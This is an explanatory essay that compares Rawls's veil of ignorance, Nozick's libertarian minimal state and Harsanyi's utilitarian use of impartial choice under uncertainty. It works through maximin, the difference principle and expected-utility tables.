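# Rawls's Veil of Ignorance and Nozick's Libertarianism as Answers to Uncertainty about One's Place in Society

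## Two books and two kinds of uncertainty

John Rawls (1921–2002) and Robert Nozick (1938–2002) were American philosophers and colleagues at Harvard. Each published a book, within three years of the other, on what a just society is and what its government may do, and political philosophers have argued about both books ever since. Bader and Meadowcroft note in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that many people credit the two books with reviving political philosophy in the second half of the twentieth century. Rawls defended equal liberties together with an economy arranged for the benefit of its poorest members. Nozick defended a state that does little more than keep the peace.

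Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles should govern the basic institutions that distribute rights and the benefits of cooperation in a society. He opposed utilitarianism, the doctrine that a society should aim at the greatest total or average well-being, and thought its critics had found faults in it without building a system to replace it. He based his own method on the social contract. Hobbes and Locke had imagined people living without a government and asked what government they would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they did this mainly to settle when political authority is legitimate. Rawls imagined people agreeing on something more general, the principles for judging any constitution or economy. In this situation, which he called the original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides people's class, talents and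 place in society from them, so that none can rig the rules in their own favour. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, fair opportunity, and economic inequalities only where these do the most for the worst-off.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from rights that people have before they agree to anything, and argues that these rights leave very little room for the state. A minimal state may protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but it may not tax some citizens to help others or forbid activities for people's own good. Nozick admits in the preface that he came to these views reluctantly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he had been a socialist as a student at Columbia and changed his mind mostly because of conversations with Bruce Goldberg, a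 fellow graduate student at Princeton. The book won a National Book Award in 1975.

Nozick's book contains two separate arguments that bear on Rawls. The first is the entitlement theory, on which people justly own whatever they came by through just acquisition, just transfer or the correction of past injustice, regardless of the resulting distribution. In the second, at the end of the book, Nozick describes a society in which people are free to found, join and leave communities of every kind. This argument rests on doubts about whether anyone knows what the best society is. Nozick first gave this part as a talk in 1969, two years before Rawls's book came out, and he says in a footnote that he leaves out the moral case for liberty so that this part can stand independently of the rest.

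The two men were on good terms. Rawls thanks Nozick in his preface for help and encouragement in the last stages of writing. Nozick thanks Rawls for written comments on chapter 7, which attacks Rawls's theory, and he opens the attack by telling political philosophers that they must now work within that theory "or explain why not". They also shared an objection to utilitarianism. One person may sensibly put up with pain today for a larger benefit next year, but a society is not one person, and when it makes some people suffer for the good of others, those who suffer and those who benefit are different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both dismiss utilitarianism too easily, since a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to minimize harm no matter who bears it, without treating society as a single person. From their shared objection, Rawls concluded that principles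 must be ones that everybody would accept in a fair agreement, while Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit another, regardless of any such agreement.

Some later writers, most notably the technology investor Peter Thiel, think that despite this disagreement, Rawls and Nozick reason in the same way about an indeterminate future. On this view, both focus on fair procedures because neither has a definite picture of the future.

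### Risk and deep uncertainty

Whether that is right depends on what people do not know in each man's argument, since "not knowing" covers several conditions. Someone who bets on a roulette wheel faces risk, because she cannot tell where the ball will land but knows the odds exactly. Someone who wonders how her country will be governed in two hundred years faces deep uncertainty, because she has no reliable probabilities and no obvious way of getting any.

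The standard way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest sum. Rawls agrees that this is the natural rule, but people cannot apply it without probabilities, and he designs the original position so that the people in it have almost none. They cannot tell what their society is probably like or what place they will probably have in it.

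There are two well-known ways to choose all the same. The first is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of any other. Rawls illustrates it with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

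The worst outcome is a loss of $700 under the first decision, a loss of $800 under the second, and a gain of $500 under the third. So anyone who follows maximin takes the third and ignores the larger sums at the right of the table.

The second way is the equal-chance assumption, which older books call the principle of insufficient reason. If nothing favours one outcome over another, one treats them all as equally likely and calculates as if under risk. Applied to Rawls's table, this gives an average of about $433 for each of the first two decisions and $633 for the third. The third decision is therefore best under both rules, so the table does not show how much the rules can differ.

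A lottery that Rawls discusses a few pages later does show it. There are two options and two possible circumstances, and n can be any whole number from 1 upwards:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option one | 0 | n |
| Option two | 1/n | 1 |

If n = 10, option one yields 0 or 10, and option two yields 0.1 or 1. Under maximin, one chooses option two because its worst outcome is better by 0.1. If the two circumstances are equally likely, one chooses option one on the basis of the average, which is 5 for option one and 0.55 for option two.

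The gap widens as n grows. With equal chances, option one averages n/2 and option two averages (1 + 1/n)/2, so option one has the higher average for every n from 2 upwards. The guaranteed payment that makes option two attractive under maximin also shrinks towards zero. At n = 1,000, someone following maximin gives up a possible 1,000 for a guaranteed thousandth. Option two has the higher average only if the probability of the good circumstance is below 1/(n² − n + 1), which is one in 91 for n = 10 and roughly one in a million for n = 1,000.

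Rawls raised this lottery himself, and he concedes that maximin may be reasonable while n is small but becomes irrational somewhere along the sequence. He raises it because his own principle for the economy seems open to the same objection. If inequalities must benefit the worst-off, then whether the rich may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that real societies never face that choice. With equal liberties and open careers also in place, he expects that as the better-off gain, the worst-off will keep gaining too, at least up to a point. This is a claim about how economies work, and it could be false. Even if it is true, it defends only his economic principle and doesn't support maximin as a general rule of choice.

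Rawls writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choosing under uncertainty, and calls it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He claims that the original position is such a circumstance, partly because the people in it have no odds they can rely on.

The equal-chance assumption also depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a person could be rich or poor, her chance of being poor is a half. If she could be rich, middling or poor, it is a third, though she has learned nothing new. Rawls says that the people behind his veil cannot list the circumstances they might be in, let alone work out how each choice would end. That counts against assigning equal chances to those circumstances. It is also a problem for maximin, which requires knowing the worst outcome of each option, so Rawls claims only an analogy between his argument and the maximin rule.

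### Not knowing one's place and not knowing the future

There is a second distinction, and the comparison between Rawls and Nozick turns on it. It concerns what people are uncertain about.

A brother and sister face uncertainty about place if they divide their late parents' furniture into two lots and then toss a coin for who takes which. They know what is in both lots but not which one each will get, so each has a reason to make the division fair. A woman who joins a new settlement with an untried constitution faces uncertainty about the future. She knows who she is, what she is good at, what she wants from life and what position she will hold there, but not whether the settlement will flourish or whether its way of life will turn out to be good. Uncertainty about the future, as used here, includes not knowing which society or way of life will prove best.

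Either kind of uncertainty can come with or without known odds. The coin gives the brother and sister a one-half chance each, whereas people behind Rawls's veil have no odds for their place in society. Insurers have good figures for house fires, but nobody has figures for the new settlement.

Rawls's argument depends on uncertainty about one's place in society. The people in the original position still understand politics, economics and psychology, and Rawls sets no limit on the general facts available to them. Nozick's closing argument depends on uncertainty about which kind of life or society is best. He lists dozens of people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, the baseball manager Casey Stengel and the reader's own parents, and asks whether one kind of life could really be best for all of them. Even if there were one best society, he argues, human beings are too complicated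 for anyone to work out its plan in advance, and he compares those who try to cavemen designing the best society for all time. He thinks it is better to let people try many communities and abandon the ones that fail. To do that, people have to know their own tastes and values fairly well, or they could hardly tell which community to leave.

The division is imperfect, because Rawls's veil is unusually thick. Besides people's place in society, it hides their values, the wealth and culture of their society, and which generation they belong to. But actual people know these facts, at least roughly, and Rawls removes them on purpose so that nobody can exploit them. Nozick is concerned with something no one knows, and the only remedy he offers is to try things out.

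In one place Rawls comes close to Nozick's sort of doubt. Utilitarians usually say that their principle would protect liberty in practice, because a free society will be a happier one. Rawls answers that the people in the original position would rather secure their liberties directly than leave them to "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations". This is distrust of forecasts about how societies will turn out, and a reader can fairly cite it to compare him with Nozick. But it is only a supporting argument, because even if the people behind the veil could predict perfectly how every society would work, they still would not know which person they were going to be, and Rawls would still have his reason for asking them to choose.

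## Rawls: choosing the rules without knowing who you are

The original position is a thought experiment that anyone can enter at any time, by arguing about principles of justice using only reasons that would still count if they did not know who they were. Rawls warns against picturing it as a meeting of everyone who will ever live. He assumes that if the original position is fair, whatever people would agree to in it is fair too.

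The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an imaginary contract binds nobody. Rawlsians reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the agreement helps people see what follows from convictions about fairness they already hold, and creates no new obligations. On this view, someone who rejects the result has to show that the set-up misrepresents those convictions or leaves some out.

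### Who is choosing, and what they want

Rawls calls the people in the original position the parties. They are rational in the sense economists usually assume, meaning that they have consistent preferences and choose whatever is most likely to further their aims. Rawls adds the unusual assumption that they feel no envy, so none of them would accept a loss merely to leave others with less. Because real people do feel envy, he later asks whether living under the principles would make people so envious that the society could not last. If it would, the parties have to reconsider the principles.

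The parties are also "mutually disinterested", meaning that each tries to advance their own aims and takes no interest in anyone else's. This does not make them selfish, because their own aims may include helping others. One of them may turn out to be a nun who has devoted her life to the sick. In later versions, Rawls describes the parties as trustees, each acting for one citizen. A trustee who gave a client's savings to another trustee's client would be failing at the job, even if the motive was generous.

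Rawls could have made the parties care about others instead of making them ignorant of their own place, but then he would have had to say how much they care. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers whether they should care about others half as much as about themselves, or a fifth as much, and finds no clear answer. Ignorance has a similar effect, because someone who might turn out to be anyone has to think about how the rules would work for everyone.

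The parties do not know what they want from life, so they need some other way to tell which principles would be good for them. Rawls's answer is the idea of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory* (von Platz, 2017) lists them as basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, access to offices and the powers that go with them, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. By the last of these, Rawls means features of a society, such as equal citizenship, that let people feel that they and their plans are worth something.

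The parties assume that they want more of these goods. Someone who turns out to be a hermit may have no use for money, but nobody will force him to take it. The parties also know that, whatever their lives are like, they will need the ability to form and change a plan of life and the ability to understand fair terms and keep to them.

### What the veil hides

Besides class, talents and values, the veil hides people's sex and race, and even whether they are inclined to take risks or to be pessimistic. The parties do know that resources are moderately scarce and that people's aims conflict, because without scarcity and conflict nobody would need principles of justice.

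Rawls uses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite to show what goes wrong when people bargain with full knowledge. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they must divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather they both played at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Luke therefore has more to lose if they fail to agree, and on Braithwaite's analysis Matthew gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the same analysis would let him drum whenever he liked. Rawls thinks a fair division cannot depend on who is better placed to make threats.

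According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the people in John Locke's social contract know their own wealth, sex and race, so most of them could rationally agree to give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government. This would leave a small class of propertied white men in charge.

Hiding which person one is would be enough to stop this kind of bargaining. Someone behind this thin veil knows everything about the society, including what its members want, except which member he is. The economist John Harsanyi used a thin veil to argue for maximizing average utility. Rawls's thick veil also hides what people want, because unjust institutions shape people's desires. In a segregated society many people will have racist preferences, and anyone who gives equal weight to every desire will give weight to those too.

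Bargaining makes no sense behind the thick veil, because no party knows which terms would be better for her. And since the parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, an argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls says that we can therefore look at the agreement from the standpoint of one person picked at random.

### The list and the two principles

Rawls gives the parties a list of principles to choose from, and they compare the entries two at a time until they all agree on the best. Besides his own two principles, the list includes total and average utilitarianism, as well as perfectionism, the view that society should promote human excellence in art, science and culture. It also includes mixed views that protect equal liberties and otherwise make average well-being as high as possible, and views that weigh several considerations case by case.

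Rawls excludes selfish principles from the parties' options by requiring that a principle name no particular person, apply to everyone, be public, settle conflicting claims and serve as the final standard. "Everyone must serve Pericles" fails because it names someone, and "Everyone may do as they please" fails because it doesn't settle what happens when two people want the same field. The parties would be left with the second principle only if they failed to agree on anything else.

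Since the argument depends on the list, it can show at most that Rawls's principles are better than the known alternatives. He admits that some principle nobody has thought of may be better. He later wrote that if libertarian principles such as Nozick's are missing, one should add them, and that the parties would still choose Rawls's. If he is right, libertarians have to object to the original position itself. Nozick does, arguing that people behind the veil cannot take into account how anyone came by their property.

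In their later wording, Rawls's two principles are roughly these:

1. Everyone has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same set for all.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must go with positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be of the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society (the difference principle).

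The basic liberties are a definite list that includes freedom of thought, conscience and association, the right to vote and take part in politics, the freedom and physical safety of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. The list also includes the right to hold personal property, but not a general right to own land and factories and leave them to one's heirs. Rawls thinks a just society could be a market socialism or a democracy with widely spread private capital, depending on its history. He rules out laissez-faire capitalism, which Nozick's minimal state would allow.

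Under fair equality of opportunity, two children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have roughly the same prospects, even if one's mother is a surgeon and the other's is a cleaner. This requires more than the absence of legal barriers.

Rawls ranks his principles strictly, with liberty first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle third. So a government may not take away some people's votes because they block policies that would make the country richer. Nor may it exempt students from a military draft for the sake of efficiency, even though the exemption might help the economy and encourage people to learn useful skills. He thinks a draft restricts liberty so drastically that only the defence of liberty can justify it. He allows limits on the basic liberties where a society's circumstances make it impossible to establish them, but only as far as the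 limits help to bring those liberties about.

Rawls also describes how the parties might arrive at the difference principle. None of them can expect more than an equal share, and none has a reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. They then notice that some inequalities, such as higher pay for long training, could leave everyone better off. Since they feel no envy, they have no reason to forbid these. But whoever gains least could have kept an equal share, so in effect that person can veto these inequalities.

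### Lifting the veil in stages

The parties choose only principles, so people still have to write a constitution, pass laws and decide cases. Rawls divides the work into four stages, and people know more at each successive stage. The parties first choose the principles from behind the full veil. Delegates to a constitutional convention then learn about their society's resources, level of development and political culture, and design a constitution that protects the basic liberties. Legislators pass social and economic laws to satisfy the second principle. People have all the facts only at the last stage, when judges and officials apply the rules and citizens follow them.

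Rawls lets delegates and legislators learn about their society without yet telling them their own place in it, which is the one fact they could exploit. This would be an odd arrangement if he meant the veil to stand for the difficulty of foreseeing how a society will turn out, because legislators need every forecast they can get.

Rawls acknowledges that uncertainty about outcomes arises at the legislative stage. It is fairly easy to see whether a constitution protects the basic liberties, but much harder to tell whether a tax law does the most for the worst-off, and he expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about that.

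### Three societies and the maximin rule

Suppose the parties had to choose between three societies. The numbers are shares of primary goods such as income.

| | One person in five | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 1 | 100 | 80.2 |
| Society B | 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Society C | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Maximin picks B, where the worst place is 30, against 1 in A and 25 in C. The equal-chance assumption favours A, which has the highest average. The difference principle also favours B, because the poorest do best there, even though C is perfectly equal. Moving from C to B benefits everyone, so Rawls thinks the poorest have no reason to complain that others gain more.

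The strongest reason to choose A is that it gives a higher expected share than B unless the chance of landing in the poorest group is above roughly 58%. One reason to choose B instead may be that income is not the same as well-being. If each doubling of a share adds the same amount to a person's well-being, B has a higher average well-being than A, and even a utilitarian would choose it. Rawls accepts that if people are cautious enough about risk, the average principle comes very close to his own. But the choice of B would then depend on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, and he wants a firmer basis for it.

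He finds it in three conditions, which he takes from the economist William Fellner. According to Rawls, maximin makes sense when:

- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- the minimum that maximin guarantees is good enough that the chooser cares little about getting more;
- the other options could turn out in ways that the chooser could hardly accept.

How well the table fits these conditions depends on the standard of living each number represents. If 30 buys a secure and decent life and 1 means destitution, B looks sensible. If 1 is already a comfortable income and people with 100 are millionaires, turning down A looks timid.

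In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls put the missing probabilities first. In a restatement of his theory thirty years later, he gave them only "a relatively minor role" and said that the other two conditions are the crucial ones. He made this change because philosophers and statisticians disagree about the equal-chance assumption, and he did not want his case to depend on it. He still thought that the parties have too little information for well-founded probabilities, and he wanted this condition to hold at least to some degree.

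This change weakens the idea that the veil is an answer to deep uncertainty. If the parties learn that they have exactly one chance in five of being among the poorest in A, they face ordinary risk. On Rawls's later argument they should still refuse A, as long as life with 1 is intolerable and life with 30 is good enough. They still need to be uncertain about their own place, because otherwise the four in five who do well in A would vote for it. So the argument needs uncertainty about place and very high stakes, but much less deep uncertainty than the first version suggested.

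### Religious freedom, and promises people can keep

Freedom of conscience is the clearest example of such stakes. The parties know that people hold different religious and moral beliefs, but not whether their own are those of the majority. Suppose that one principle guarantees everyone equal freedom of worship, while another lets the majority faith restrict the others. Someone who chose the second principle, betting that he belonged to the majority, might gain a little extra freedom for his own church. Rawls argues that a person who would take this bet does not understand what religious conviction is, since believers do not regard their duties to God as something to trade. Even if the parties knew that nine people in ten belonged to the majority faith, a one-in-ten chance of persecution would be a serious risk to take for a few privileges.

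Rawls does not think the usual utilitarian reply, that free societies are happier anyway, removes the danger. He says a large majority might gain enough from fairly modest limits on the freedoms of a small, weak minority to raise total happiness, so the problem does not depend on extreme cases like slavery or an inquisition.

A more stubborn utilitarian will say that people would trade any interest for any other at some rate. People take well-paid jobs in countries where they have fewer political rights, which suggests that some people will give up some liberties for money. Rawls concedes that the two sides reach an impasse here. He can still reply that an emigrant may go home if she regrets the move, whereas the parties behind the veil are choosing for life.

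Rawls develops this point into an argument from what he calls the strains of commitment. Although the parties all reason alike, he insists that they are making an agreement, which is more demanding than a bet. A gambler who loses can try to win his money back, but the parties must stand by the principles they accept permanently, so they can agree in good faith only to principles they could live by wherever they end up. Someone who accepts average utility cannot complain if the greater good later requires limits on his religion, because he knew that this might happen. If he can already tell that he would resist, he should not agree. This argument does not depend on probabilities, since a promise one could not keep is a bad promise whether the chance of having to keep it is a half or a tenth.

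Critics can fairly point out that the fortunate face strains as well. Someone who could have had 100 in A has only 60 in B and may resent it. Rawls answers that the utilitarian principle demands more, because it requires people who have less to accept still less, for their whole lives, so that people who already have more can gain further. This answer is convincing when the worst place is dreadful, but less so as the worst place improves.

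Rawls also argues for settling the basic liberties once and for all on grounds unrelated to individual losses. If rights depended on calculations of the general good, every group would have a motive to reopen the question whenever the calculations seemed to support its interests. He compares this with a chain of doughnut shops, an analogy he owes to Peter Murrell. The head office could renegotiate with each shop whenever its profits changed, or it could set one fair percentage for all of them permanently. With a fixed percentage, the head office earns less in good years but creates trust, and Rawls says there is some evidence that successful chains work this way.

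### Average utility with a floor

These arguments support equal liberties and a decent minimum, but they support the difference principle much less strongly. This becomes clear when we compare it with a stronger rival, a principle on which society guarantees everyone the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a minimum income, and beyond that maximizes average well-being.

In a fourth society, D, one person in five has 28 and the rest have 90, so the average is 77.6. A guaranteed minimum of 25 rules out society A, and D has the highest average of the remaining societies. The difference principle still favours B, because its worst-off members have 30 and D's have 28. In a population of a hundred, moving from B to D would take 2 from each of twenty people and give 30 more to each of the other eighty. Saying that money matters less to people who have more of it does not justify choosing B, because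 D has the higher average well-being even if each doubling of a share adds the same amount of well-being.

If 30 is enough for a decent life, 28 probably is too. Nobody in D faces anything intolerable, so one of the two crucial conditions for maximin no longer holds. Rawls later agreed. In the restatement he says maximin lends little support to the difference principle, and he does not use maximin when he compares that principle with average utility plus a floor. He blames his 1971 explanation for leading many readers to think that the difference principle depended on extreme caution about uncertainty.

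He offers other reasons instead, the most important of which is reciprocity. The parties start from equal shares, as in C, and allow inequalities as long as everyone gains from them. Both groups gain in the move from C to B. In the move from B to D the better-off gain and the worst-off lose, so Rawls thinks that people should agree to stop at B. The better-off have usually been lucky already, in their talents or their families, and he does not think they should use that luck to gain at the expense of people who have less. This is an attractive idea, but it depends on starting from equal shares, which a libertarian who thinks that people already own what they have earned will reject.

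Rawls also argues that the difference principle is easier to apply in public than a principle of raising average well-being. Nobody can measure well-being precisely, so arguments about whether a policy raises the average will make people suspicious, whereas anyone can look up incomes. But he has already granted that it is hard to tell which policies do the most for the worst-off, which makes this advantage smaller.

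People must also decide how high the floor should be. Rawls at first suspected that those who set it by feel would be using the difference principle without noticing. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in 1986 that the floor can have its own basis in what a person needs for a decent human life, and Rawls accepted the correction. Rawls then argued instead that such a floor may be enough to prevent a revolt but not enough to keep the poorest from becoming cynical and withdrawing from public life. He thinks they will feel like full members of their society only if they can see that other people's advantages benefit them too. A drop from 30 to 28 seems unlikely to make anyone withdraw by itself, so the argument depends on the poorest knowing and minding that others grew richer at their expense. Some would mind, but psychologists would have to find out how many. Rawls calls the case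 for the difference principle less clear and decisive than the case for the basic liberties, and he admits that the principle may have little support in public life.

### Could the parties choose at all?

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, doubts that the parties would agree on one set of principles. His example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) is three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks that each child has a serious claim and that impartial people could disagree about which is best. If so, hiding from people which child they are would not settle the dispute.

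A Rawlsian can answer that the parties have an easier task. They only have to rank a short list of principles for the basic institutions of a democratic society, not decide who gets a flute or find the best of all possible principles. Rawls would have liked to give a strict deduction, a "moral geometry", but he grants that his argument falls far short of that and depends on judging the balance of reasons. The Rawlsian reply seems good enough for the basic liberties, since the alternatives on the list could end in persecution. It is weaker for the choice between B and D, where the reasons on both sides are respectable and fair-minded people could easily disagree, much as Sen says.

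In the early 1980s, the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel argued that nobody can choose ethical principles rationally without knowing what they live for, and the veil takes this knowledge away. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people can sensibly choose the conditions for pursuing their aims before they know the aims. Almost everyone, for instance, needs personal safety and the absence of chaos. Scholars and musicians also set aside personal facts when they work, and a mathematician can check a proof without thinking about her religion.

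This answers the charge that the choice is impossible, but the choice may still be unfair to some ways of life. A devout person may want above all to live in a society where everyone shares his faith and the law upholds it. No share of income or personal freedom will give him that, and he cannot argue for it behind the veil because he does not know that he wants it. Rawls excludes such wishes because he thinks that free and equal citizens who disagree about religion could not accept institutions that depend on them. A person who does not see society in that way has no reason to accept the restriction. Von Platz concludes more generally that the original position persuades only people who already share its basic assumptions, so it cannot serve as an independent argument against utilitarians or socialists who reject them.

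## Harsanyi: the same ignorance, a different answer

The economist John Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that people judge a society fairly only if they disregard their own place in it. Harsanyi (1953) set out this idea in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* and returned to it in a longer paper in 1955, before Rawls first wrote about it in 1957. Harsanyi thought the original position was a powerful tool, but he believed that Rawls had given the people in it the wrong rule for choosing, and that with the right rule they would be utilitarians.

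### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gives the example of a man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it and would be at best a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, and it would be a moral judgement only if he chose between the two systems as if he did not know his position in either. People usually do know their position, so they have to make a serious effort to ignore it.

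The argument from there to utilitarianism has four steps:

1. The chooser compares whole societies without knowing which member he will be. In a society of n people, he gives himself a chance of 1/n of being each of them.
2. Being someone else includes having that person's tastes. If a dormitory serves a lot of fish, a fair judge asks whether the students like fish and ignores whether he likes it himself.
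3. The chooser is rational about risk. If he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, he prefers X to Z; at the same odds, he prefers a better prize to a worse one; and he accepts a few more technical conditions of this kind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that anyone who meets such conditions acts as if he were maximizing expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.
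4. The expected utility of joining a society is therefore (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, where u₁ is the first member's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. That is the society's average utility, so the chooser picks the society where the average is highest.

In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi held that this conclusion needs no "additional ethical postulates". A forum post, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, explains his point that it would be irrational for someone to give people unequal weights without knowing which of them he is.

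The second step requires Harsanyi's veil to be thin, because the chooser cannot work out anyone's utility without knowing what everyone wants. Rawls's parties lack this knowledge, so they could not begin the calculation. Harsanyi later responded to Rawls's worry about desires formed under unjust institutions by excluding hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, from the sum. This gives a better answer about a segregated society, but ignorance alone does not seem to justify it. A chooser who might turn out to be one of the racists has some reason to count their wishes, so the exclusion must come from a separate moral judgement.

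Another economist, William Vickrey, had published a similar idea in a single paragraph in 1945. Vickrey's chooser does not know what income he will have, but he keeps his own tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, thinks that someone who judges every life by his own tastes is not detached enough from his own perspective to make a moral judgement, and for this reason considers Harsanyi's version deeper.

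### What utility measures

Harsanyi's rule can be applied to the three societies of the previous section only with an assumption about how much utility a share brings. In A, one person in five has 1 and everyone else has 100. In B, the shares are 30 and 60, and in C everyone has 25. The average utilities under three common assumptions are:

| Utility is | Society A | Society B | Society C | Highest average |
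|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal to the share | 80.2 | 54 | 25 | A |
| the square root of the share | 8.2 | 7.29 | 5 | A |
| the natural logarithm of the share | 3.68 | 3.96 | 3.22 | B |

For instance, the square roots of 1 and 100 are 1 and 10, so society A scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. Scores can be compared only within a row. Extra income loses value faster in each lower row. In the last row, each doubling of a share adds the same amount, and B wins only narrowly. If the poorest in A had 4 instead of 1, A would win that row by 3.961 to 3.956, but someone following maximin would still choose B unless the poorest in A had more than 30.

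Economists infer a person's utility scale from the gambles she accepts. Suppose she can choose between a certain share and a coin toss that gives her a share of either 1 or 100. If her utility equals her share, the toss is worth the same to her as a certain 50.5. On the square-root scale it is worth 30.25, and on the logarithmic scale only 10. A cautious person's utility scale already reflects her caution. If she is frightened enough of A to choose B instead, then B has the higher expected utility for her, provided that she meets the conditions in step three. Harsanyi therefore does account for people's fear of poverty, contrary to what some critics say, and on his view a further allowance for caution would count that fear twice.

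Rawls objected that these scales mainly measure how people feel about gambling, which he thought had no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how much things matter to people. He imagines someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Those are bad odds, but the purchase makes sense if he badly needs a large sum and would hardly miss $5. Similarly, someone who takes large financial risks to go to university shows how much she wants to go.

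This is persuasive when people take risks because of their needs. But two people might benefit equally from money and still have different scales because one of them hates gambling. Sen and another economist, John Weymark, raised a more general form of this objection. Other sets of numbers rank a person's outcomes in the same order, and many of them would not give an average, so Harsanyi has to explain why the numbers derived from gambles are the right measure of well-being. Mongin thinks Harsanyi could meet this objection if preferences also included information about how strongly people hold them. Even then, if we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, they still describe her choices perfectly, but she counts ten times as much in the total.

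### From ignorance to equal chances

Mongin finds two separate moves in the first step of the argument. Harsanyi first treats an impartial judge as one who does not know who he is, and then has this judge assume an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin thinks neither move is logically compelling and the second is especially easy to attack. A chooser could be perfectly rational about risk and still think he is more likely to be a farmer than a surgeon. He would then maximize a weighted average that gives farmers more weight, and a chooser with different hunches would use different weights.

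In a footnote, Harsanyi justifies equal chances in two ways, by the principle of insufficient reason and by the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. The moral principle is more appealing, and it does not depend on how anyone lists the possibilities. But if Harsanyi relies on it, the equality comes from a belief about how to treat people, and the imagined lottery only expresses that belief. Mongin makes a related point when he writes that assuming equal treatment from the start "takes the edge off the argument".

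The second step has its own difficulty, because the chooser must compare the lives of people with different tastes. Harsanyi thinks there are facts about such comparisons. He argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so if I had your biology and life history, I would have your utility function too. We often lack the knowledge to make these comparisons well, but we make them all the time, for instance when deciding which of two friends needs our help more.

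Mongin grants the psychology for the sake of argument but still sees room for disagreement. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker envy each other. Each could understand the other's life completely and still want to swap. Behind the thin veil, two such people would each arrive at an average, but the averages would rest on different comparisons and could favour different societies. Mongin concludes that Harsanyi proves something but cannot get all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

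Harsanyi also had an argument that does without the veil, so nobody has to imagine being someone else. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit his papers of 1953 and 1955 with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. The later paper contains what economists call the aggregation theorem. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, the theorem requires that both individual and moral evaluations of risky prospects follow expected utility, and that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. It follows that the overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but a utilitarian still needs a reason to make the weights equal.

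### The quarrel over maximin

Harsanyi wrote his critique of Rawls in 1973 and published it in 1975, with a postscript on Rawls's 1974 reply. His best-known example is a man in New York who can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which he can take only if he flies there at once. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. Anyone who follows maximin must therefore stay, no matter how safe the plane or how good the job, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

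Rawls had already agreed that maximin is a bad rule for everyday choices, so the flight example alone is a weak objection to his view. Harsanyi's medical example is a stronger objection because it concerns the difference principle. Two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first would recover fully, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarians and most other people would give it to the first patient. In another example, a society must spend a surplus either on teaching mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or on training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement.

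In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the principle that society should favour its worst-off members and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and he set out to defend the principle without using the rule. He replied to the medical example that the principle is "a macro not a micro principle", which applies to a society's basic institutions and not to how doctors treat patients or universities treat students.

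In his postscript, Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He wrote that one can easily enlarge the example by asking whether a country's health budget should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change.

Harsanyi's question about numbers misreads Rawls, who distinguishes the institutions that shape people's whole lives from decisions made within them. Doctors in a hospital of any size may follow rules that would make no sense for a tax system. His objection about the health budget is better because that budget is plausibly part of those institutions. Rawls can reply that he measures how well off people are by primary goods such as income, and that he assumes for simplicity that everyone can work and take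 part in society over a full life. This reply avoids the bad result only by leaving seriously ill and disabled people for a later part of the theory.

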